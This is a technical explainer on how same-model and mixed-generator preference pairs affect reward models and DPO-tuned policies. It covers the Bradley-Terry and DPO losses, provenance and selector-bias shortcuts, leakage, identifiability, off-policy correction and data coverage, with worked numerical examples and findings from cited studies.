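# Same-Model and Mixed-Model Preference Pairs: Effects on Reward Models and Preference-Tuned Policies

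## How preference pairs are made and where generator traces enter

A preference pair is a training example for language models that consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Developers use these pairs late in training, after a model has learned from raw text and example answers, to steer it towards the answers people prefer. Raters find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may hesitate between a score of 7.3 and 8.1 but still know which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

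Language models write most of the responses in these datasets. The model that wrote a response is its generator. A same-model pair has one generator and a mixed-generator pair has two. The distinction matters because responses from different models differ in length, layout and phrasing, often in ways that have little to do with quality. If the better answers in a dataset come mostly from one model, a learner can predict the labels by recognising that model's style. Drawing both responses from one model may prevent this, but it also changes the data in several other ways.

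### From labels to scores

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers use these numbers to guide reinforcement learning, to filter data and to pick among candidate answers, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025). The pairs contain no such numbers, only labels, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores of two responses into the probability that the first beats the second:

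$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, it minimises the average of

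$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?" The chosen response explains that ice is less dense than liquid water, and the rejected one attributes the floating to trapped air. A reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model assigns the preference label a probability of $\sigma(1)=0.73$, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result as the first pair, because the probability and loss depend only on the difference.

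Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself, known in this setting as the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy that best meets this aim gives each response the probability

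$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

and the last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains, with each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a ratio, is a loss in terms of the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$:

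$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms is the implicit reward of a response. In the ice pair, with $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the reference gives it −45, so its implicit reward is 0.5. The policy gives the rejected response −62 and the reference gives it −57, so its implicit reward is −0.5. The difference is again 1 and the loss is again 0.31. A common variant divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens (word pieces) in the response, which weakens the tendency towards long answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant throughout.

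The label is the only information about quality in either loss, and using any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss. DPO also weights each pair by how wrongly the policy currently orders it. The weight is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and below 0.02 at a margin of 4. A pair that the policy already orders confidently therefore changes the policy little, regardless of what that confidence is based on.

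### Ways of building pairs

Whoever builds a preference dataset chooses which models write the responses and which selector picks the winner. The selector can be a person, a reward model, a judge model or a fixed rule. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats these two decisions separately, and conflating them causes much confusion.

The simplest way to make a preference pair is to sample two responses to the same prompt from one model. Random sampling makes the responses differ, and the selector compares them. In DPO's original recipe, the reference model writes both responses and people label them. BeaverTails, a safety dataset, took its answers from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The harmless-base part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF came mainly from one 52-billion-parameter model. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) sample 64 responses per prompt from one model and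 score them all with a reward model. They use the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the response scoring closest to two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one. This keeps the contrast large without always using the worst response.

One generator can also write both responses in a pair under different instructions. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) uses one prefix to prompt the policy for a response worth ten out of ten, which becomes the chosen response, and another to prompt it for a lower-scoring response, which becomes the rejected one. Although both responses come from the same model, any trace that the instructions leave in the text will correlate with the preference label.

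Other datasets pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and LLaMA-13B wrote the rejected ones. Curci and colleagues pair answers from larger and smaller models in the same family, for example always choosing Qwen3-4B's over Qwen3-0.6B's. This saves the cost of labeling, because the larger model's answer is always chosen and no person or judge has to read either one. Such fixed-role pairs rest on the delta learning hypothesis, which Scott Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, that a model can learn from a reliable gap in quality between two responses even when neither is outstanding.

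Human text can also serve as the preferred response. Gutenberg-DPO, a creative-writing set, pairs chapters from public-domain books with a language model's attempts at the same chapters. Xiao, Wang and colleagues list it at 918 pairs in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The human chapter is always preferred, so the roles are as fixed as in orca_dpo_pairs. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, however, "human-chosen" refers to the preferred response in an existing dataset, which a model may well have written.

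The largest collections draw answers from a pool of models. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and 17 models, from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B, and randomly picked four different models to answer each prompt. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Because each answer to a prompt comes from a different model, every pair is a mixed-generator pair, but the same model can supply the preferred answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another. Cui and colleagues included several sizes from the same model series so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. They also added a randomly drawn principle to the instructions for each answer, which varies the style further without tying it to preferred or rejected answers. Nectar similarly collects seven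 responses per prompt, which GPT-4 ranks from best to worst.

### Same generator and on-policy are separate questions

A preference pair is same-model if one model generated both responses. It is on-policy if the model being trained, or a recent checkpoint (saved version) of it, wrote them, so the same pair can be on-policy for one model and not for another. BeaverTails consists of same-model pairs, but they are on-policy only for the Alpaca model that produced them.

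| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Same-model pair** | EuroLLM-9B trains on pairs drawn from its own 64 samples per prompt, in the main experiment of Zhang and colleagues | EuroLLM-9B trains on pairs that another model, aya-3B, wrote on both sides, in a further experiment of Zhang and colleagues |
| **Mixed-generator pair** | On one side only: GPT-4o writes the chosen response and the trained model writes the rejected one, as in the GPT4o+Self data of Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct trains on Qwen3-4B's answers as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, in Curci and colleagues |

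The GPT4o+Self pairs in the lower left cell count as mixed-generator pairs, even though the trained model writes half the text, because GPT-4o always writes the chosen response and the trained model always writes the rejected one. The trained model's own style therefore appears only in rejected responses. For both sides of a mixed-generator pair to be on-policy, they would have to come from two versions of the policy, such as the current model and a slightly earlier checkpoint. Two such versions are likely to write much more alike than GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model do.

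### The provenance shortcut

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, model A always supplies the chosen response and model B the rejected one. A puts headings in every answer and B never does. A's answers are also better, so every label is correct. A reward model that has learned only to give 4 points to a response with headings and 0 to one without would have a margin of 4 on every pair. It would assign each label a probability of 0.98, have a loss below 0.02, and order all 1,000 pairs correctly.

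Given the ice question again, the reward model will assign a 98% probability that the incorrect trapped-air answer with a heading is better than the correct answer without one. Checking the labels would not have prevented this, because they were all correct. Adding a thousand more prompts for the same two models would not have helped either, because every new pair would repeat the pattern.

A learner takes a provenance shortcut when it uses traces of the generator, instead of response quality, to predict which response is chosen. This requires that the generators write recognisably differently and that one wins more often than the other, though neither condition has to hold perfectly. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that in preference benchmarks for generated video, the identities of the two generators alone predict 74% to 78% of the human labels.

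If A writes both responses, both contain headings and the detector gives each 4 points. The margin is zero, the probability is one half, and the loss is 0.69, the same as for random guessing. To lower the loss, the reward model has to use another feature that differs between the two responses.

Even when both responses come from model A, the selector may prefer one for a superficial reason. If A used headings in only half its answers and the selector happened to like headings, a detector could again distinguish chosen from rejected responses, but the trace would come from the selector. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links stylistic biases in reward models to imbalances of this general kind between chosen and rejected responses in their training data. Such a bias is a real fault in the data, but it does not depend on having two generators.

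### What else changes when the generators change

An experimenter who replaces mixed-generator pairs with same-model pairs and sees a better model cannot credit the missing shortcut straight away.

Same-model pairs also tend to have a narrower quality gap and a weaker best answer than mixed-model pairs. GPT-4o's answer may be far better than a small model's, while two samples from the small model may be almost equally good. Sampling more responses can widen the gap, because the best of 64 is likely to beat a poor response by more than the best of two would. The number of samples and the rule for picking the rejected response are therefore part of the treatment.

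A change of selector is often unavoidable, because the rule "the stronger model wins" cannot label a pair that one model wrote. A reward model or a person has to choose instead, and that change alone can affect the results. *SimPO* (2024), which introduces a relative of DPO, reports that performance rose markedly when the reward model ranking the generated responses was replaced with a stronger one. A selector can also favour particular generators. Curci and colleagues list similarity between judge and generator, along with length and formatting, among the things that influence judge models. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judges a pool that includes its own answers. In Curci and colleagues' own comparison, a judge ranks the pooled pairs while model size decides the fixed-role ones. Because the selectors differ, they also build a pool without a judge.

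Responses also differ in how far they are from what the trained model would write. DPO adjusts the probability that the policy assigns to the exact text of a response, and the policy may almost never produce text like that of a very different model. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), a study of code generation, measures this distance as the average likelihood of a response under the reference model. To separate distance from quality, the study samples eight candidate rejected responses per prompt from one generator, then selects some with high likelihood and others with low likelihood. It keeps a prompt only if the selected responses pass the same fraction of unit tests and differ in length by at most 32 tokens. Few other experiments control quality and length this closely.

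Moving from the GPT4o+Self data to pairs in which the trained model wrote both responses changes four things at once. There is no second generator, a reward model picks the winner instead of a fixed rule, the gap between the responses probably narrows, and the chosen response becomes on-policy. Wang and colleagues include a version in which a reward model also picks the winner between GPT-4o and the trained model, which makes the selection methods more similar but leaves the other differences in place.

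The swap in the top row of the table is a cleaner comparison, since EuroLLM-9B trains on same-model pairs both times and the same reward model selects them. But aya-3B is smaller than EuroLLM-9B, and Zhang and colleagues sampled it at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. Its 64 answers to a prompt are probably more alike, so the off-policy pairs may also have given EuroLLM-9B less contrast to learn from.

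## What theory says same-model sampling removes and leaves

The simplest provenance shortcut uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a list. Its accuracy depends only on how often the feature occurs in chosen responses and in rejected ones. We can therefore calculate, with simple arithmetic, how much of the shortcut disappears when one generator writes both responses and how much a selector can restore.

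### The accuracy of a single feature

Let $f(y)$ equal 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it does not. A classifier that uses only $f$ guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both responses have it or neither does. Curci and colleagues define its accuracy as

$$\text{Acc}_f=P\big(f(y_c)>f(y_r)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(f(y_c)=f(y_r)\big)$$

Write $a$ for the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and $b$ for the share in which only the rejected one does. The other pairs are coin tosses, so the accuracy is $a+\tfrac12(1-a-b)$, or $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$. Adding the pairs in which both responses have the feature to $a$ gives $p_c$, the feature's rate among chosen responses. Adding the same pairs to $b$ gives $p_r$, its rate among rejected ones. The difference $a-b$ therefore equals $p_c-p_r$, and

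$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

The absolute value covers features that are more common in rejected responses, where the classifier does better by reversing its guess.

Suppose that in a dataset of fixed-role pairs, the chosen-side generator uses lists in 80% of its answers and the rejected-side generator uses them in 30%. The gap is 0.5 and the classifier's accuracy is 75%. If the two generators use lists independently, only the chosen response has a list in 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 6%. The classifier gets the 56% right, plus half of the remaining 38%, where both responses or neither have a list, for the same total of 75%.

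### Fixed roles, prompt domains and pools

Curci and colleagues' Proposition 1 is this formula applied to fixed-role pairs, with each generator's rate of using the feature in place of $p_c$ and $p_r$. The gap is the same for any number of prompts.

Their proof assumes that the two responses are independent. Real pairs often violate this, since almost any model will write a list when asked for a recipe and almost none will when asked for a poem. The derivation above doesn't use independence, so the formula still holds. It also holds after a selector has sorted the responses into winners and losers, provided that $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates after sorting. This matters for same-model pairs, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ can differ only once the responses have been labeled.

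A dataset can have a gap of zero overall and still have large gaps within particular kinds of prompt. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics problems, on which the chosen-side generator uses headings 90% of the time and the rejected-side generator 20%. The other half are requests for advice, where the rates are 10% and 80%. Overall, both generators use headings in half their answers, and the single-feature accuracy is 0.50. But a reward model also reads the prompt, so it can learn to favour headings in mathematics and disfavour them in advice, which makes it right 85% of the time. Curci and colleagues state this as a corollary to Proposition 1, applying the same formula within any domain of prompts. Mixing generators therefore protects against the shortcut in a domain only if the generators' roles vary within that domain. A dataset that used one fixed pair for mathematics and another for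 advice would contain four generators and still have a strong shortcut in each half.

Proposition 2 covers pooled pairs, where the generators change from one pair to the next. The gap in the formula becomes the average of many gaps, some positive and some negative, which partly cancel. Suppose a pool contains only the two list-using generators, the one with the 80% rate wins 60% of the time, and lists don't affect which response wins. The list rates are then 0.60 among chosen responses and 0.50 among rejected ones, and the accuracy drops from 0.75 to 0.55. Every pair still has two generators, so the improvement comes entirely from letting either one supply the chosen response.

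Curci and colleagues need two conditions for the accuracy to reach exactly one half. The selector must respond only to features that people want, such as correctness, and the spurious feature must be uncorrelated with those features across the pool. The second condition often fails. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will predict the label even with a perfect judge, because the stronger models will win more often. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pool does not obviously reduce this correlation, because it comes from the population of models.

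### Selector bias in same-model pairs

When the same generator produces both responses, every feature has the same expected rate in each response before labelling, within every domain of prompts. If the selector's choice is unrelated to lists, the rates stay equal after labelling and the accuracy is 0.50. This is the basic argument for same-model sampling, and it holds however distinctive the generator's style is.

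Now suppose the generator uses lists in half its answers, and the selector chooses the response with a list 70% of the time when only one of the two has one. With two independent samples, exactly one response has a list in half of all pairs. That response is chosen in 35% of all pairs and rejected in 15%, so the accuracy is 0.60.

The problem grows when a developer samples many responses and pairs the best with the worst. Take a selector that always prefers lists. With two samples, the chosen response lacks a list only if both do, which happens a quarter of the time, and the accuracy is 0.75. With eight samples, the chosen response has a list unless all eight lack one, and the rejected response lacks a list unless all eight have one. Each exception has a probability of 1 in 256, so the accuracy is about 0.996. For a generator that uses lists at rate $p$ and a developer who draws $n$ samples,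 the general formula is

$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^n-p^n\big]$$

Even a rare feature becomes a good predictor with enough samples. A feature that occurs in 5% of answers has an accuracy of 0.55 with two samples and 0.98 with 64.

Few selectors judge responses only by whether they contain a list. In a milder model, the selector's score is the response's quality, which is normally distributed across samples, plus a fixed bonus if the response contains a list. The right-hand column below uses a bonus that makes the response with a list win 70% of the time when only one of the two samples has one.

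| Samples per prompt, best against worst | Selector always prefers lists | Selector gives lists a modest bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.74 |
| 64 | almost 1 | 0.86 |

The shortcut becomes much stronger even though the modest bonus that creates it stays the same, because the highest of many scores is likely to include the bonus and the lowest is likely to lack it.

Choosing less extreme responses weakens the shortcut, but it may also teach the model less about quality. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) draws 200 responses per prompt and compares pairs from different points in the distribution of reward scores. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one two below, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than with the conventional pairing of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring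 responses. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.63%. In the modest-bonus model, the list shortcut has an accuracy of 0.83 for the wide pair and 0.57 for the narrow one. The pairs with the weaker shortcut in this model therefore gave much worse training results, presumably because the two responses were also close in quality.

The bias lies in the selector, so developers have to correct it there. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) corrects reward models' length bias, which would otherwise carry over into the data they select. It balances the reward models' training sets between pairs with a longer winner and pairs with a shorter winner, and adds a term proportional to length to the training loss. Measuring the effect of a correction requires keeping the generator fixed. *BiasReducer* (2026)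 uses an original and an edited reward model to select from identical pools of 16, 64 or 256 responses, so any difference in the winners' length or quality comes from the reward model alone.

Even a selector that makes no mistakes can leave a shortcut. Suppose that 70% of one generator's correct answers contain lists but only 30% of its incorrect answers do, perhaps because it uses lists when it works through a problem carefully. If each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer and the selector always picks the correct one, lists predict the label with 0.70 accuracy. The correlation between lists and correctness comes from the generator itself, so more samples from that generator will reproduce it.

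### Reliance on a feature that predicts nothing alone

A learner may still rely on a feature whose single-feature accuracy is 0.50. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO comes to rely on a spurious feature. The feature may differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, which is the gap $p_c-p_r$. It may also correlate with differences in the features that matter, even when its own average difference is zero. The paper calls this second route leakage.

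In a small example of leakage, the chosen response is always better. In half the pairs, it is better by 3 points and only the chosen response has a list. In the other half, it is better by 1 point and only the rejected response has a list. A learner that scores quality at one unit per point and gives lists no weight gets margins of 3 and 1, for an average loss of 0.18. If it also subtracts one unit for a list, both margins become 2 and the average loss falls to 0.13. The penalty helps because it enlarges the margin on the close pairs, where the loss is highest. The learner therefore learns to penalize lists, even though they are equally common among chosen and rejected responses and so don't predict the label on their own.

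The example assumes that labels always favor the higher-quality response. If people made errors at exactly the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the quality difference, unlimited data would drive the weight on lists to zero. But developers commonly label same-model pairs with a reward model that always picks the response it scores higher, which makes the labels deterministic, as in the example.

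Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. They make them by rewriting a chosen response, for example to change its formatting, and then picking the winner at random. With $m$ for the difference in implicit reward between the two versions, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

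This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $m$ is zero, and rises to 1.13 when $m$ is 2 or −2, so it penalises a policy for favouring either version. Ties on which the policy is already indifferent give no training signal, so Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest margins. Under their assumptions, including a log-linear policy (one whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, apart from a normalising term), this is the best selection that uses only the margins.

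Balancing a dataset is a weaker measure. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) adds pairs with the opposite bias to the original ones, so that the average style difference cancels. It acknowledges that this does not remove leakage when style and factual content remain correlated across pairs. Same-model sampling has the same limitation because it also equalises averages but leaves these correlations in place.

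### Traits that one generator never varies

The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both depend only on differences between the two responses in a pair. This makes same-model sampling attractive, but it also limits what the data can teach. If a generator always uses headings, or never does, no pair differs in headings, so the data contain no information about how much a heading is worth.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives the general condition for rewards that are weighted sums. Let $d$ be the list of feature differences in a pair. Two sets of weights, $\beta$ and $\beta'$, assign the same probability to every choice exactly when

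$$(\beta-\beta')^{\top}d=0$$

for all the pairs in the data. The data determine the weights only if the pairs between them contrast every feature, and every combination of features, that the weights could tell apart.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and $w$ points for a heading, and is trained on pairs from a generator that always uses headings. The weights $w=4$, $w=0$ and $w=-4$ all produce exactly the same loss. But when a correct answer without a heading is compared to an incorrect answer with one, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer winning is 0.05 for $w=4$, 0.73 for $w=0$ and 0.99 for $w=-4$.

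Same-model pairs still constrain how a reward model scores a rare trait, but only weakly. If a generator uses headings in half of its responses, 50% of pairs will have one response with headings and one without, compared with only about 4% of pairs if it uses them in 2% of responses.

The claim that this harms reward models trained on real same-model pairs is an inference, not a measured result. The closest published support is *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), which treats preference data as a causal inference problem. It assumes that a response affects people's preferences through a limited set of underlying features, such as tone, length and accuracy. One of its conditions for learning what each feature contributes, called latent positivity, is that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data. When two features always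 occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects.

An experiment on UltraFeedback varied the correlation between two features, truthfulness and instruction-following, and labelled the pairs with a known formula that used both. On test data where the features were negatively correlated, reward models trained on uncorrelated features were 64.5% accurate, and those trained at a correlation of 0.9 were 57.8% accurate. On new data with the same correlation as in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the drop. The correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, which suggests that pooling generators does not by itself provide every combination of the two features either.

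Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied features that vary together, not a feature that one generator holds constant, and they describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary. A reward model also starts from a language model that has learned much about text. How it treats headings will depend on that starting point and on what it learns about related features. The result may well be sensible, but the preference data provide no check on it.

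Collecting same-model pairs from many generators only partly solves this. If one model varies its use of headings, its pairs will provide the missing contrast. But a dataset that compares each model only with itself doesn't show whether one model's typical answer is better than another's. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed set of items are comparable only if chains of comparisons connect the items, and that for reward models, a meaningful comparison requires similar comparisons in the training data. Features that the models share can provide these links, but a habit that is constant within each model and differs between models cannot.

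### When the policy moves away from its data

An arbitrary weight on headings is tolerable in a reward model that ranks only its original generator's answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward model scores a policy whose answers change in response to those scores. Whether the data are on-policy then matters, even when one generator wrote every pair.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the standard procedure. An initial policy $\pi^1$ writes two responses to each prompt, people label them, and a reward model learns from the labels. With unlimited data, training finds the parameters $\theta^{\circ}$ that minimise the expected loss on pairs from $\pi^1$. After some reinforcement learning, the policy has become $\pi^i$. The best parameters for judging its responses are now $\theta^{*}$,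 which minimise the expected loss on pairs from $\pi^i$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^{\circ})\ge\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^{*})$$

The two sides are equal at the start, when the policies are the same, and generally differ afterwards. More pairs from $\pi^1$ bring the estimate closer to $\theta^{\circ}$, not $\theta^{*}$. The reward model is therefore a statistically inconsistent estimate of the one needed for the later policy.

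For example, suppose that people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can represent only a straight-line relation between length and reward. If $\pi^1$ writes answers of 100 to 200 words, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, so training against this reward model makes answers longer. Once they reach 400 to 600 words, the best-fitting line slopes downwards, but the reward model still gives longer answers higher rewards. More pairs from $\pi^1$ would not correct this, because the best fit to its shorter answers would still slope upwards.

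The argument holds only if the reward model cannot represent the true reward, which Ackermann and colleagues take to be the usual situation for human preferences. A reward model that could represent the true curve, and had data that determined all of it, would fit both policies equally well. The unconstrained-trait argument doesn't depend on this limitation, because in that case the reward model can represent the correct weights but the data don't determine them.

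Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's responses would solve the problem at some expense. Ackermann and colleagues instead reweight the old pairs, multiplying the loss on each by

$$\frac{\pi^i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_r\mid x)}$$

so that pairs the current policy is likely to write count for more. In theory this recovers $\theta^{*}$ as the data grow. The guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, however, because a few pairs can then dominate the training. For language models they therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001, among other adjustments, which leaves them close to 1. The reweighted reward models still led to better policies in their experiments.

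The correction requires the probability that the original generator gave to each response. Developers can compute it if they sampled the pairs from one known model, but usually not if the pool includes a model available only through a commercial interface. Same-model data therefore have a practical advantage unrelated to style.

### Coverage in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to become outdated, but its loss doesn't constrain how much probability the policy gives to responses missing from the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The preference data compare only A and B, and the best fit makes A three times as likely as B. A policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 achieves this ratio. A policy with probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96 does too, so it has the same DPO loss,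 even though it answers with C almost every time.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version. Given any policy that minimises the DPO loss, one can redistribute probability arbitrarily among responses that never occur in the data, and scale the probabilities of the other responses to match, without changing the loss. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had reached the same conclusion for an infinitely large dataset, so collecting more data does not solve the problem unless the data covers a wider range of responses.

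Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how much the data must cover for training to succeed. They assume that the reference model writes both responses, so the pairs are same-model and, at the start of training, on-policy. Their global coverage condition requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, prompt and response. They prove that DPO cannot guarantee a good policy without it. The condition is extremely demanding, because it includes policies that always give one particular response. If the reference model assigns an average probability of one half to each token of a 100-token answer, $C$ must be at least $10^{30}$.

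Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage, meaning the bound has to hold only for policies within a certain distance of the reference model. This requirement differs from DPO's because the two methods enforce that distance differently. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and penalizes it for departing from the reference model, usually by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the example with three responses, the divergence is 0.10 for the sensible policy and 1.39 for the one that nearly always answers C. DPO evaluates only the responses in its dataset, so it cannot distinguish these two policies.

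In practice, a language model does not assign probabilities to unseen responses at random. Kim and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting where responses do not influence one another, a training step does not change the probability of a response missing from the data. But when they trained a real model on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose. Song and colleagues argue that such generalisation is essential to DPO's success because it can help the policy produce good responses that the data do not contain. It can also extend a stylistic preference to contexts where nobody intended it to apply.

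These results favour data that cover the responses the policy is likely to give, which is a different matter from having one generator. Same-model pairs from the trained model cover that region at the start and drift out of it as training proceeds. Same-model pairs from some other model may miss much of it from the beginning, while a varied pool may reach more of it. Kim and colleagues recommend repeated rounds, in which the developer updates both the reference model and the data. They prove that this converges in a simple model where the policy is a normal distribution around a linear prediction. After $t$ rounds, the remaining fraction of the initial error in the prediction's weights is

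$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2ts^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the initial policy. With $\beta=0.1$ and $s^2=1$, about 5% of the error remains after one round and 1% after five. The proof assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in every round. A normal distribution satisfies this automatically, whereas a few samples per prompt from a language model leave almost all possible responses unseen.

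## How easily chosen and rejected responses can be told apart

A reward model can use provenance as a shortcut only if the generators write recognisably differently, and current models do. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a single response. It was right for 97.1% of held-out responses, compared with 20% for guessing. With only two candidate models, as in a mixed-model preference pair, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

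### Identifying the generator from its text

Formatting is only part of what reveals which model wrote a response. Sun and colleagues ran the same test on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then removed one kind of evidence at a time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy with four open models (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 96.3% |
| Responses limited to one paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% |
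| Responses in plain text, without lists or bold | 91.4% |
| Responses that another model had paraphrased | 92.2% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with all words replaced by a placeholder | 77.7% |

Formatting alone is usually enough to identify which model wrote a response, and so are the words alone. A developer who strips the headings and lists from a mixed-generator dataset therefore leaves most of the evidence of which model wrote each response.

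How easily a classifier can identify the source of a response depends on the prompt. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, to tell apart responses from models in eight families. It reached 81% accuracy, against a chance level of 12.5%. When they tested it on a prompt collection it had not been trained on, accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice but only 36% for rewriting a supplied passage, where the prompt fixes most of the content. Different models' responses are therefore probably easier to tell apart in a preference dataset made up mostly of open-ended requests than in one made up mostly of editing tasks.

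Closely related models are harder to tell apart, which matters because many fixed-role datasets pair a large and a small model from one family. Sun and colleagues' classifier separated pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with 63% to 86% accuracy. Modarres and colleagues got 61% for Llama-3.1-8B against Llama-3.1-70B, but 94% for two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters, so a shared name doesn't reliably show that two models write alike.

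Modarres and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems and applied the learned change in weights at seven increasing strengths. Their classifiers told neighbouring strengths apart with only 51% to 53% accuracy for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen. When the responses in a pair come from two successive checkpoints of a policy, it may therefore be hard to tell which checkpoint wrote which, although preference training could change a model's style more than this fine-tuning did.

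These classifiers mostly classify one response at a time, whereas the reward-model and DPO losses compare two responses to the same prompt. Modarres and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They took each response's embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text) and subtracted the average embedding of all the candidate models' responses to that prompt. With two candidates, this leaves half the difference between their embeddings. The subtraction raised accuracy in telling Gemma-2-27B from Gemma-2-2B from 73% to 88%. Tests on single responses may therefore understate how much of the trace a preference learner can use.

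How well that trace predicts the label depends on how often each generator wins. If one of two models wins 60% of the time, a learner that identifies the generator of every response can still predict only 60% of the labels from that information.

### Length and formatting in fixed-role pairs

Curci and colleagues measured how often the chosen response was longer than the rejected one. They kept the prompts from an existing preference dataset but replaced its responses with ones from fixed pairs of models. The original responses came from a pool of models, and a judge model selected the preferred ones.

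| Source of the pairs (chosen over rejected) | Median difference in characters | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 723 | 86.96% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 510 | 81.66% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 524 | 81.49% |
| Judged pool | 64 | 55.25% |
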